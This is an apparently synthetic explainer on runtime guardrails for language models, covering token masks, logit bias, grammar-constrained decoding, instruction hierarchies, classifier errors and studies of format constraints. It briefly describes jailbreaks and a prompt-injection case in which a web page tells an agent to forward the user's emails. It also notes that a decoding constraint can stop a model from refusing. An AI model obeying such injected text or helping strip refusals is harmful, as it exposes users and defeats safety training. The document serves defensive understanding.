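# Decoding constraints and topic-aware modes as runtime guardrails for language models

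## How a language model writes, and where a rule can act on it

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Companies build them into chat assistants, customer-service desks, coding tools and agents that send emails or run commands for a user. Nearly all of these companies want to limit what the model writes. A bank wants its assistant to stick to banking, a software firm wants answers that its other programs can read, and the company that made the model wants it not to help with weapons. A runtime guardrail is a control that enforces such a limit while the model runs.

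The simplest guardrail is a filter that lets a text through or stops it. Two other kinds change how the system generates an answer. A decoding constraint bars certain pieces of text, or makes them less likely, as the system chooses what to write next. A topic-aware mode switches on depending on the subject of the conversation and may change the model's instructions, its internal steering, or which model answers.

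### Tokens and probabilities

A language model writes text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) gives the usual vocabulary size as 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. A common word is typically one token, while rare words and technical terms take several, so a rule against a word has to cover every sequence of tokens that spells it.

At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. In Barolo's example, after the words "The study found that", a model might give 8% to "participants", 6% to "women", 5% to "men" and 3% to "students", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens. The system picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text.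 This repeats until the system picks a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length.

Decoding turns the model's probabilities into a token. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) separates this into two stages. The decoder first reshapes the probabilities, then draws a token at random from the result. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to a dart landing at random on a line of length one, where each token has a piece as long as its probability. Reshaping changes the pieces before the throw. The temperature setting either lengthens the long pieces or makes all the pieces more even. Top-p sampling, a common default in chat systems, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to, say, 0.9, removes the others and stretches the remaining pieces to fill the line.

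Without the deletion, if the implausible tokens together held 3% of the probability at every step, an answer of 500 tokens would almost certainly contain at least one of them. The rest of the answer would then build on that mistake, because each token's probability depends on all the text before it.

For example, a customer asks a shop's assistant whether the shop opens on Sunday, and the assistant has so far produced "We are". To keep the sums short, we assume only three tokens can come next: "open" with probability 0.6, "closed" with 0.3 and "not" with 0.1. If the model picks "not", it computes new probabilities for the token after "We are not", and "open" now gets 0.9. If it picks "open", "Sundays" then gets 0.4. The probability of the whole continuation "not open Sundays" is the product, 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.036. The probability of "open" rose from 0.6 to 0.9 because "not" came before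 it. These probabilities also depend on the customer's question and any instructions before it. If the instructions included "The shop never opens on Sunday", the initial 0.6 would probably fall sharply. Written instructions generally work this way, by adding tokens that later ones depend on.

### Hard and soft constraints

Now suppose the shop's owner dislikes the word "closed". The owner has two ways to act on the decoding step.

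A soft constraint lowers the probability of unwanted text without excluding it. For example, the logit_bias setting, which Microsoft documents for the OpenAI models it hosts, adds a number between −100 and 100 to a chosen token's score before the decoder samples the next token. A value of −1 divides the chosen token's odds by e, about 2.7. A hard constraint is a rule that no output can break. To enforce one, the decoder applies a mask, a list of the tokens that may come next, and gives every other token a probability of zero.

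| Next token after "We are" | No constraint | Soft (−1 on "closed") | Hard ("closed" masked) |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | 60% | 74% | 86% |
| closed | 30% | 14% | 0% |
| not | 10% | 12% | 14% |

A logit bias of −100 has nearly the same effect as a mask. It divides a token's odds by about 10^43, which leaves the probability above zero but in practice bans the token, as Microsoft describes it. Top-p sampling already sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero, so a policy mask needs no new machinery to do the same to tokens that break a rule.

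Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026) describe the general procedure in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*. At each step, a component called the completion engine takes the text so far and tries every token in the vocabulary as the next one. It returns a mask, which is a list with a one for each token that keeps the text within the rules and a zero for each token that does not. The decoder multiplies the token probabilities by this mask and draws the next token from those that remain. Neither the model nor the prompt changes. The rules can be far more complex than a list of banned words. For example, a mask based on a grammar, a finite set of rules that defines which strings are well formed, can force every answer into valid JSON, a standard data format.

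The table also shows that the assistant can still tell a customer the shop is shut when the probability of "closed" is zero. It can say "not open Sundays", and the probability of that phrase rises from 0.036 to 0.051. A mask guarantees that particular strings won't appear, but most policies are about meaning, which other strings can still express.

### Why training does not do the same job

In safety training, which comes earlier, the provider adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers from which the model computes its scores, so that harmful continuations score low and refusals score high. One large advantage over a mask is that the effect of training can carry over to wordings nobody listed.

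Training cannot reduce a token's probability to zero, because the softmax raises e to the power of each score, and e to any power is positive. The small chances that remain add up over a long text. If an unwanted token has a one in ten thousand chance of appearing at every step, an answer of a thousand tokens will contain it about 9.5% of the time.

Training's other weakness is coverage. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives several reasons why the company's models depart from its published rules. Training can lag behind the rules or teach something that conflicts with them. It can't cover every situation that arises at scale, and a model can give the right answers in training for reasons that produce wrong answers elsewhere. A provider can't easily fix these problems within hours, whereas a change to a mask or a set of instructions takes effect on the next request.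 Training is still necessary, because anyone writing runtime rules for a badly trained model would have to anticipate everything. OpenAI describes its monitoring and policy enforcement as further layers around the model.

### Who sets the policy, and who controls what

A deployed model's policy is the set of rules about what it should and should not produce in a given product. The provider, the developer and the user all write this policy. The provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, trains the model and usually runs it. The developer builds a product on the model through the provider's programming interface, and the user types the messages.

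OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. System rules, which only OpenAI can set, come next, followed by developers' instructions, users' instructions, and finally guidelines. Context alone can displace a guideline. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing. Quoted text and web pages have no authority unless a higher instruction grants it.

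Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which developers (Anthropic calls them operators) customise the model within Anthropic's bounds and users adjust it within the developer's. Anthropic's example is an airline that tells its assistant not to discuss the weather. A new employee given this odd-looking instruction would guess that the airline doesn't want to seem to be predicting delays, and the model should give the airline the same benefit of the doubt. Users also have some entitlements that a developer cannot take away, so the ranking is not strict.

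These rankings tell the model whom to obey, and they hold only as well as training has made them hold. What each party physically controls is a firmer matter:

- The provider holds the weights, the decoder, its own classifiers and the router, the component that decides which model answers.
- The developer holds the standing instructions and whatever settings the provider exposes, and can put checks of its own around the model.
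- The user, in an ordinary chat product, holds little besides the text of the messages.

No text a user types can remove a mask, because the decoder applies it. A written instruction is more vulnerable, because the user's words enter the same sequence of tokens and affect the same probabilities. A developer can remove any guardrail it added itself, but not one that runs on the provider's machines.

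Providers have been restricting users' control over decoding. Microsoft listed logit_bias and temperature among the settings that OpenAI's o3-generation reasoning models did not accept. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026, can reject requests that set the temperature or top-p, or that supply the opening words of the answer. But anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and whoever runs it also controls the decoder, so the original provider cannot enforce its runtime controls.

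### Four places for a rule

When a customer asks a bank's assistant which party to vote for, a rule can act at any of four points. It can act on the request, by blocking the question before it reaches the model. It can act on the choice of mode or model, by detecting that the subject is politics and switching to instructions to decline and return to banking. It can act on each decoding step, for instance by masking the names of parties, though that would be clumsy in this case. Or it can act on the finished answer, by checking it and withholding it.

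Researchers classify guardrails in different ways. *SoK* (2025), a survey of defences against misuse, sorts them into those that work before, during and after the model's computation. The middle group consists of methods that inspect the model's internal state for signs of an attack. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) defines a guardrail more narrowly, as a layer that takes the model's finished output and accepts, alters or suppresses it. This definition makes measurement easier because it separates the guardrail from the model, but it excludes decoding constraints and topic-aware modes, which both shape the text before it is finished.

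Real systems apply rules at several points. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early toolkit from the chip company NVIDIA that checks the incoming message, steers the conversation along paths the developer wrote for particular subjects, and checks the answer before the user gets it.

### Errors and attacks

A topic-aware mode depends on how accurately the system judges the topic. That judgement often comes from a safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that decides whether a request or an answer falls in a restricted category, such as instructions for making explosives. The classifier can produce a false positive, such as blocking a chemistry teacher's question about why fertiliser needs careful storage, or a false negative, such as mistaking a bomb-maker's question for chemistry homework and allowing it.

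Rebedea and colleagues measured how often harmful and helpful prompts were blocked, using GPT-3.5-turbo as the judge. On its own, GPT-3.5-turbo blocked 93% of a set of harmful prompts. Adding checks on both the request and the answer raised this to about 99%, and the system also blocked 2% of an equally large set of helpful prompts.

Those figures are excellent for a test set that is half harmful and half harmless, but real traffic is mostly harmless. If one request in a thousand is harmful, then out of 100,000 requests the checks would stop 99 of the 100 harmful ones and 1,998 harmless ones, so about 95% of the requests they stopped would be harmless. How a system handles flagged requests therefore matters a great deal. Some systems use a fallback, sending these requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. False positives also affect billing. In September 2026 Anthropic resumed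 charging for refusals that arrive before any output, but only in three categories where it measures few false positives.

Some model errors result from deliberate attacks. A jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should prevent, such as rewording a refused request for a forbidden recipe until the model provides it. In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually a third party who hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise a web page that contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's emails. Rebedea and colleagues (2023) treated the two terms as near synonyms, but the distinction is worth keeping because in an injection the user is the one who needs protecting. Anthropic trains its models to treat instructions inside an email or a document as information about that document, not as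 commands to follow. This defence has the same limits as other training.

The three most important questions about a decoding constraint or a topic-aware mode are what it guarantees, what drawbacks it has, and how it fails. The guarantee may be a certainty about the form of the output, a measured rate on a test set, or only a tendency, and it may hold against users but not against developers. Masks can make a model's answers worse, classifiers reject some harmless requests, and every extra check takes time and computing power. Failures can happen because the rule doesn't fully match its purpose, because the system misjudges the topic, or because someone controls the part of the system where the rule is applied.

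## OpenAI's Structured Outputs and decoding under a grammar

A program that reads a model's answer needs it in an exact format. If a booking system requires a date and the model writes "sometime next Friday", the booking fails. Developers used to insist on the format in their prompts, check each answer, and ask again when the format was wrong. In August 2024 OpenAI launched Structured Outputs, which enforces the format in the decoder. The developer supplies a schema that describes the fields and value types the answer must have, and the decoder rules out any output that doesn't match it.

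OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) gives results from the company's own test on complicated schemas. An older model, gpt-4-0613, matched the schema less than 40% of the time, while the new gpt-4o-2024-08-06 with Structured Outputs matched it every time. Most of that improvement came from the new model, which OpenAI had trained to understand schemas and which scored 93% without the mask. The mask added the last seven points, which matter a lot to developers because at 93% about one response in fourteen breaks the program that reads it.

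### From a schema to a mask

Suppose the shop with the Sunday question wants a green or red sign on its website. Its schema requires one field, "open", whose value is true or false. The steps below follow OpenAI's description and *Constrained Decoding*, a guide from XGrammar, an open-source engine that does the same job.

1. The provider converts the schema into a grammar. The shop's grammar has two rules. An answer is an opening brace, the word "open" in quotation marks, a colon, a value and a closing brace. A value is either true or false.
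2. As the model writes, a parser tracks the position in the grammar. After `{"open":` the position is just before a value.
3. The parser finds every token that can come next and still leave a route to a valid ending. Before a value, these are spaces and tokens that begin the words "true" or "false".
4. The decoder masks all other tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity.
5. The decoder rescales the remaining probabilities and draws a token, and the process returns to the second step.

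OpenAI chose context-free grammars, whose rules can refer to themselves. In a web page, for example, boxes can contain other boxes, and the decoder has to close every box it opens. A finite state machine is simpler, but it has a fixed number of states, so it can't track nesting beyond a certain depth. The drawback of OpenAI's method is a delay the first time a developer sends a new schema. In 2024 this was typically under 10 seconds, and up to a minute for complicated schemas.

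Rescaling can make an unlikely answer the most likely one. Suppose that just before the value, the model gives "true" a probability of 0.3, "false" 0.1 and the word "no" in quotation marks 0.6. The mask removes "no", and rescaling raises "true" to 75%. The website then shows a green sign three times out of four, even though the model had put 70% on a negative answer. XGrammar's guide recommends also describing the format in the prompt, because the mask affects only the sampling. If the prompt says the field takes true or false, most of that 0.6 should move to "false".

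As of August 2026, OpenAI's documentation recommends Structured Outputs over JSON mode, an older setting that guarantees valid JSON but no particular fields. The decoder can also enforce constraints on values, such as requiring a username to start with @ or a temperature to lie between −130 and 130. A schema can have up to 5,000 fields and ten levels of nesting. Every field must appear in the answer, but the developer can allow "null" as the value of a field that may be empty. Structured Outputs also covers the arguments a model writes when it calls a tool.

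### Soundness, completeness and the mismatch with tokens

A constrained decoder is sound if every output it finishes obeys the rule. It is complete if it never removes a token that could still lead to a valid output. A decoder that always answered `{"open": false}` would be sound but too incomplete to be useful.

Both properties depend on the third step, where the parser determines whether an unfinished text can still become valid. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to write a sum of odd numbers with an even total and has so far written "1+2". A decoder that rejected the 2 would be incomplete, because the model could go on to write "1+221". A sound decoder has to reject a second plus sign as the next token, because that would leave the even number 2 in the sum. A parser can determine exactly whether a valid completion exists under a context-free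 grammar, but for rules about what a program means, the problem is undecidable in general and a decoder has to approximate.

Completeness is harder than it looks even for JSON, because tokens don't line up with the grammar. A grammar is built from small symbols called terminals, such as a brace, a quotation mark or a number. One token may cross the boundaries between them, holding a space and a quotation mark, or a closing brace and a comma. In *Guiding LLMs The Right Way*, Beurer-Kellner, Fischer and Vechev (2024) call tokens that cross these boundaries bridge tokens. They asked a model to describe a person in JSON. Without constraints, the model used a single token for the space and quotation mark before the first field name. A naive mask, which didn't account for bridge tokens, allowed a space or a quotation mark but not the token that contains both. The model produced a tab instead, followed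 by a string of tokens to which it would normally have given a low probability.

This affected accuracy as well as spacing. The team had Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, answer school maths problems in JSON. It got 41.5% right with no constraint, 30.8% with the naive mask and 41.8% with DOMINO, the team's own decoder. The naive mask lets the model spell any JSON document one symbol at a time, but it blocks some tokens that could form part of valid JSON, and the model assigns probabilities to tokens rather than to whole strings.

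DOMINO does most of its work before the model starts writing. For each position inside a symbol, it records which symbols each token in the vocabulary would finish, cross or begin, and arranges these records in a tree. While the model writes, the parser checks only the branches of the tree. After "(12" in a simple arithmetic grammar, the first level of the tree contains another digit, a plus sign or a closing bracket. The next level contains the token "+1", which combines a plus sign with the start of a new number. When DOMINO looked only one level further, Mistral 7B got 10% of the problems right, fewer than with no lookahead. DOMINO matched the unconstrained score only when it followed every branch to its end.

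With this full search, DOMINO intervenes only when the output would otherwise be invalid, which Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call minimally invasive decoding. Masking does not change any tokens in an answer that would have been valid without it.

The preparation took between one and five seconds for most of the grammars the team tried, and about 20 seconds for the programming language C. Park, Zhou and D'Antoni (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding*, report that existing methods take much longer, with over 30 minutes of preparation or over a second per token. Their own method prepares 17.71 times faster. The two teams presumably considered quite different grammars or vocabularies, but on either estimate the delay matters most when the grammar changes with every request. When the schema stays the same, a constraint can even save time, because much of a JSON answer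 is predictable. DOMINO produced answers to the maths problems up to 1.77 times as fast as the unconstrained model.

### How masking distorts the odds

Even a sound and complete mask changes which valid answers the model is likely to give. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. The token x follows A with probability 0.01 and B with probability 0.9. The rule requires the second token to be x, so the only allowed strings are Ax and Bx.

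| String | Model's own probability | With masking | Model's odds, allowed strings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ax | 0.9% | 90% | 9.1% |
| Bx | 9% | 10% | 90.9% |
| All others | 90.1% | 0% | 0% |

At the first step the mask removes neither A nor B, because x can follow either token, so the decoder picks A 90% of the time. At the second step it must produce x, however improbable x is under the model. It therefore outputs Ax 90% of the time, although Bx is ten times as probable as Ax under the model.

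Masking made both strings more likely. At each step, it divides the probability of an allowed token by the total probability of all the tokens allowed there. That total is never more than one, so the probability of an allowed string never falls. For Ax the totals are 1 and 0.01, so its probability rises from 0.009 to 0.009 / (1 × 0.01) = 0.9, a factor of 100. For Bx they are 1 and 0.9, so its probability rises from 0.09 to 0.09 / (1 × 0.9) = 0.1, a factor of about 1.1. The biggest gains go to the strings where masking removed the most probability, which is roughly the opposite of what a user would want.

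Masking can distort the odds less when the model usually obeys the rule without it. OpenAI's model did so 93% of the time on its benchmark. Valid strings keep that 93% under masking, which redistributes only the remaining seven percentage points, so the result can be at most seven points from the right odds. The model in the example obeys the rule only 9.9% of the time, so the error could be as large as 90 points. Training a model on schemas and masking its output therefore work well together.

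Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, found the same distortion in a real model. When they asked Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, it did so about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit binary strings that start with 1. Eight of these strings end in 1, yet under the mask the model produced one of them only 30% of the time. About half the time it started with 0, and the grammar then allowed only 00000.

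Banning a word can cause the same problem. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a ban on "malaria". The model writes that a growing number of mosquitoes "raises the risk of", and the mask blocks "malaria" only at that point. The model then has to finish the sentence with another word, which may well make it false. A better method would make the model less likely to start the sentence.

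### Grammar-aligned decoding

Both teams have the same ideal, which is to take the model's probabilities for complete strings, remove those of forbidden strings, and multiply the rest by the same factor so that they add up to one. This preserves the ratios between allowed strings. If the model rates "Potatoes were first cultivated in South America" 100 times more likely than the same sentence about Africa, and the rule allows both, the ratio remains 100 to 1. Kim and colleagues prove that, of all the distributions that obey the rule, the resulting distribution is the closest to the original model. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

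To sample from this ideal one token at a time, the decoder needs to know how promising each token is. Park, Wang and colleagues define c as the probability that the model, if it continued freely from a given point, would end up with a valid string. The correct rule is then:

probability of the next token ∝ model's probability × c after that token

In the example, c is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. The weights are 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for B, which restores the ten-to-one ratio. Plain masking treats every c above zero as one.

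For a real model, c is a sum over every possible continuation, which takes too long to compute exactly. Park, Wang and colleagues' algorithm, ASAp, estimates c from earlier samples. It starts with plain masking. Suppose the first sample is Ax. In drawing it, the decoder masked 99% of the probability after A because it was on forbidden tokens, so it lowers c for A to 0.01. On the second draw, the weights are 0.009 for A and 0.1 for B, so B comes up 92% of the time. Once the decoder has drawn B as well, it lowers c for B to 0.9, and the odds are exact.

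Real grammars have far more branches, and ASAp can be very slow. The team drew 2,000 samples per problem from Mistral 7B. On one string-programming problem, ASAp produced 1,588 correct samples and plain masking produced 12. On another, where ASAp's estimates improved slowly, it produced 69 and plain masking produced 363. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), when invalid strings are common, ASAp performs much like drawing whole answers and discarding the invalid ones, because the number of errors it has to discover grows exponentially with length. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) instead proposes Markov chain Monte Carlo methods, which revise a sample repeatedly until its distribution approaches the ideal.

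In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) train a very small model before the first request arrives. They draw 1,000 unconstrained answers for each grammar, note which are valid, and train the model to predict validity from the parser's position and the candidate token. They use this prediction in place of c. Across 14 grammars for a logic task, this brought the output four to five times closer to the ideal than plain masking did, as measured by KL divergence. A sample took 2.5 seconds with the faster of the two main versions, 3.0 with plain masking and 16.6 with ASAp. The team stopped ASAp after 100 samples per grammar, when it was on average further from the ideal than plain masking. The results on database queries were more mixed. The team tested only four queries, and plain masking was still the best on one of them.

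Another approach is to change the language model itself. *GrammarRL* (2026) does this with reinforcement learning. On two tasks, a single pass of the trained model under the grammar beat methods that generate ten times as much text. The paper only compared task scores here and didn't measure whether the original ratios stayed the same.

### GUARD: a trained proposal and rejection sampling

Kim and colleagues prove that training cannot, in general, produce a model that follows the ideal distribution without a special decoder. The proof assumes that P ≠ NP, the widely held conjecture that some problems have solutions that are quick to check but not quick to find. For example, a model might write a hard puzzle followed by a guess at the solution, under a rule that accepts only correct solutions. If the model followed the ideal distribution, it would write only solvable puzzles. Anyone could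 then find out whether a puzzle is solvable by looking at the probability the model gives it, but no fast model can give probabilities that answer this question for every puzzle.

Their alternative, GUARD, allows for imperfections in the trained model. The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which draws complete texts from the original model until one obeys the rule. This follows the ideal distribution exactly but wastes a lot of computation, and the A and B example would need about ten attempts per valid string. GUARD first trains a second model, the proposal, to imitate the ideal distribution, then applies rejection sampling to the proposal's output. Every text it returns obeys the rule because it discards those that don't.

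The quality of the proposal determines both the speed and the remaining distortion, through an exact formula:

KL(ideal, proposal) = KL(ideal, output) − log(acceptance rate)

Suppose the trained proposal picks A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, and x then follows A 50% of the time and B 95% of the time. The proposal generates Ax with probability 0.10 and Bx with probability 0.76, so GUARD accepts 86% of its drafts. Ax makes up 11.6% of the accepted drafts, close to the ideal 9.1%. The left side of the formula is 0.154, and the right side is the sum of 0.003 from distortion and 0.151 from discarded drafts. Neither term on the right can be negative, so any training that lowers the left side also lowers the upper limit on both.

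In the team's first experiment, a small model, Gemma-2B, had to write 30 tokens containing the word "amazing". Before training, it succeeded once in 435 attempts, an acceptance rate of 0.0023. Training raised the rate to 0.416, or about 2.4 attempts per text. In the second experiment, GPT-2 had to write very positive endings for stories with gloomy openings. Training raised the rate from 0.005 to 0.306. Asking for "amazing" in the prompt, without training, also raised the acceptance rate a good deal, but the texts became more alike and tended to use the word near the beginning. Prompting worked best as a starting point for training.

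GUARD can enforce any rule that a program can check on a finished text, including rules that no grammar can express. But each new rule requires its own round of training, with a budget of 800,000 samples in the first experiment. And because GUARD checks only the finished text, a chat product could not show the answer as the model writes it.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Kim and colleagues suggest using GUARD for safety policies, but note that it enforces only the filter it is given. If the filter wrongly accepts a text, GUARD can return that text without any warning. A grammar has the same problem because it describes only the form of a text, so unsafe text can still satisfy it.

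The biggest gap is the text field, where only the quotation marks and any pattern the developer sets are constrained. The rest can be almost anything, including an invented address or instructions for making a weapon. OpenAI has warned since the launch that values can be wrong, such as a mistaken step in a calculation. Its documentation adds that the model always tries to fill in the schema and may make things up if the input is unrelated. A developer who asks for the name, date and participants of an event but passes in a soup recipe may get an invented event. OpenAI suggests telling the model in the prompt to return empty values in such cases, which is again a soft constraint.

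Developers who don't need free text can restrict the field to a list of fixed values. An assistant that can only answer "billing", "delivery" or "other" cannot explain how to make a weapon, though it can still choose the wrong category for a complaint.

Soundness also applies only to outputs that finish. JSON allows any amount of space between its elements, so a mask never blocks the model from adding more. OpenAI warns that in JSON mode, a model without an instruction to write JSON may produce spaces and line breaks until it reaches the token limit. Each of those tokens is valid, and the output could still end as valid JSON at every step. To help prevent this, the API returns an error if the word "JSON" doesn't appear in the conversation. The token limit or a content filter can also cut off an answer in Structured Outputs, so a developer's program has to check why the model stopped before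 it reads the result.

### Refusals and the author of the schema

A safety-trained model usually declines dangerous requests in ordinary sentences, which don't begin with the brace that a JSON object requires. If a maths tutor's schema has fields for the steps and the final answer but none for a refusal, the mask sets the probability of such a refusal to zero, however much safety training had raised it. Rescaling then gives that probability to tokens that fit the schema. The model might still decline inside a text field, but the developer's program would treat the refusal as a solution. If the schema allows only numbers and fixed choices, the model may have no way to decline at all.

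OpenAI solves this by putting refusals outside the schema. The model can decline instead of producing output that fits the schema, and the API returns its words in a separate field called "refusal". The developer's program can check for this field and show the user a suitable message. This weakens the format guarantee slightly, and OpenAI lists refusals among the cases in which an answer may not match the schema. But it lets the model refuse even when the developer never thought about refusals. The model's training still determines whether it declines.

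Researchers found in 2025 that whoever writes the decoding constraint can use it to prevent a model from refusing. The developer writes the constraint for a hosted model, while anyone who runs an open-weight model can write one. A provider that hosts its own model can keep the refusal field available regardless of the schema and check the finished answer with its own classifier.

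## Experiments on whether output constraints make answers worse

Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether a model gives worse answers when it has to write them in a fixed format. Developers who want a format usually ask for it in the prompt and also mask the tokens that would break it. Early experiments often changed both at once, so their results couldn't show which one caused any drop in quality.

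### The 2024 claim and its critics

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared answers in ordinary prose with answers in JSON and similar formats. GPT-3.5 Turbo was among the worst affected models. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it got 77% right in prose, 49% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 30% in JSON mode. On Last Letter, a puzzle that asks for the last letters of four names, the scores were 57%, 25% and 2%.

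Much of that last collapse happened because GPT-3.5 Turbo, in JSON mode, always filled in the answer field before the reasoning field, so the reasoning came too late to improve the answer. On classification tasks, which need less reasoning, JSON mode often did as well as prose or better. Gemini 1.5 Flash picked the right diagnosis from 49 options in 42% of cases when answering in prose and 85% in JSON mode.

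Kurt replied in *Say What You Mean* on behalf of .txt, a company that sells structured-output software, and objected mainly that the prompts didn't match. One of the JSON-mode prompts included an instruction to use "the tool" but didn't name a tool or mention JSON. When Kurt gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the same prompt with and without a mask, it scored 77% on Last Letter with the mask and 73% without. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) later found more mistakes, which they reported in *Thinking Before Constraining*. For Shuffled Objects, a puzzle about who has what after a series of swaps, two of the original prompts listed seven options but included an instruction to choose one of four.

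In *Structured Outputs Can Hurt the Performance of LLMs*, Castillo (2024) repeated Kurt's experiment and reached the same conclusion about Llama. But GPT-4o-mini still did worse on Shuffled Objects under OpenAI's Structured Outputs, scoring 90% compared with 95% in prose. With three worked examples in the prompt, it scored 66% compared with 93%. Bad prompts seem to explain much, but not all, of the original result.

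### Separating the instruction from the mask

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it with a mask. Each model answered the same questions freely, then with a prompt that asked for a format, then with that same prompt and a mask. The drop in performance from free answers to the format prompt is the effect of the instruction, and any further drop is the effect of the mask. They tested ten models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, on competition maths, graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles and open-ended writing.

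On the three reasoning tasks, the instruction lowered the six open-weight models' scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and the mask lowered them by another 1.6. Six models, three tasks and four formats make 72 combinations, 39 of which showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of those, the loss appeared before any masking, and in the other three it appeared only with the mask.

| Model | Free answer, % correct | Change with instruction | Change with instruction and mask |
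|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B (open) | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B (open) | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo3.1-32B (open) | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| Olmo3-7B (open) | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B (open) | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron3-nano (open) | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| gpt-5-nano (closed) | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| gpt-5.4-nano (closed) | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
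| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The table averages over three versions of the prompt, so the open models' figures don't match the 3.9 exactly.

The mask had a larger effect than these averages suggest in one case, competition maths in JSON. There, the instruction lowered the six open models' scores by 6.6 points on average, and the mask lowered them by a further 4.3. A JSON text field can't contain a plain line break or a stray backslash, and mathematical working is full of both, so the mask may have interfered with the reasoning itself.

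Lee and colleagues point to answer length as the reason the instruction hurts. The formatted answer was shorter than the free one in 71% of cases, and right answers turned wrong most often where the length had changed most. The models seem to have cut their reasoning short. Adding examples and a description of the schema to the prompt didn't recover most of the loss.

In the writing tests, five models lost between 4.8 and 15.7 points when they had to write directly in LaTeX, with another AI model as the judge. To check whether the markup itself had lowered the scores, the team removed it and had the bare prose judged again, but the scores barely changed.

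Three of the four closed models showed almost no loss from the instruction, and the exception, gpt-5-nano, is the oldest of them. A format therefore doesn't have to make a model reason worse, though the team couldn't tell whether the companies had trained their models to avoid the loss or whether better models generally avoid it.

But gpt-5.4-nano did very badly under masks for formats other than JSON. On the maths problems, it gained two points with a JSON mask but lost 29 with a LaTeX mask and 59 with an XML mask. It filled the answer field with placeholders, such as a promise to solve the problem by algebra, instead of calculating. The older gpt-5-nano scored 87% on an XML prompt where gpt-5.4-nano scored 30%. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI's training for structured output concentrated on JSON and didn't carry over to other formats. This is a serious concern for anyone writing a custom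 grammar for a policy, because such a grammar is probably even less familiar to the model than XML.

The team counted right answers as correct even when their format was invalid. That's sensible for measuring reasoning, but it leaves out the benefit of the mask, which raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%. If valid and invalid outputs are right equally often, about 32% of the unmasked answers were both right and valid, compared with 51% of the masked ones. A developer whose program needs the format should keep the mask and try to recover the lost accuracy in other ways.

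### A proof that masking cannot hurt

*Constrained Decoding: Harmful or Beneficial?* (2026), which Nguyen, Silva and two colleagues published in October, goes further and argues that a well-designed mask can only help. It divides constraints into three types:

- A format constraint fixes the shape of the output, such as JSON with one text field for the answer.
- A validity constraint also rules out answers that can't be right. In the AIME maths competition every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the mask can exclude everything else.
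- A reasoning constraint restricts the working, for instance by making the model begin with "Let's think step by step".

The proof holds the prompt and the reasoning fixed and considers only the final answer. It uses the fact that masking never lowers the probability of an allowed string, because rescaling divides that probability by totals of at most one. A right answer that the mask allows therefore can't become less likely, and it becomes more likely if the mask removes any token the model might have chosen along the way. The conclusion also holds for a decoder that always takes the most probable token, as in most of the paper's experiments, because if the right answer was the model's top choice at every step and the mask allows it, it is still the top choice.

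The proof's main assumption is that the right answer satisfies the constraint. A validity constraint meets this assumption and rules out many wrong answers, so it should help most, and it did. On Last Letter, Llama3-8B got 53.6% right when it reasoned in prose and then answered in JSON. A format constraint left that score unchanged, but requiring exactly four letters raised it to 71.0%. This 17.4-point gain is the largest the paper reports. In one case the model had correctly worked out the letters a, a, d and y but then wrote "aaday", and the constraint changed this to "aady". The stronger Qwen3.5-27B gained only one point. Reasoning constraints were less reliable. Forcing the opening phrase generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on the AIME problems by 6.6 points.

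Some of the paper's other gains are less impressive than they look, because it counts an answer as wrong if it isn't in exactly the required format. Gemma2-9B scored 0% on GSM8K when the prompt asked for JSON but nothing enforced it, and 86.7% with constraints. The model could do the maths without constraints, since it scored 83% when it could reason in prose first. The paper counts JSON wrapped in a Markdown code block as a failure, although many developers would strip the wrapping.

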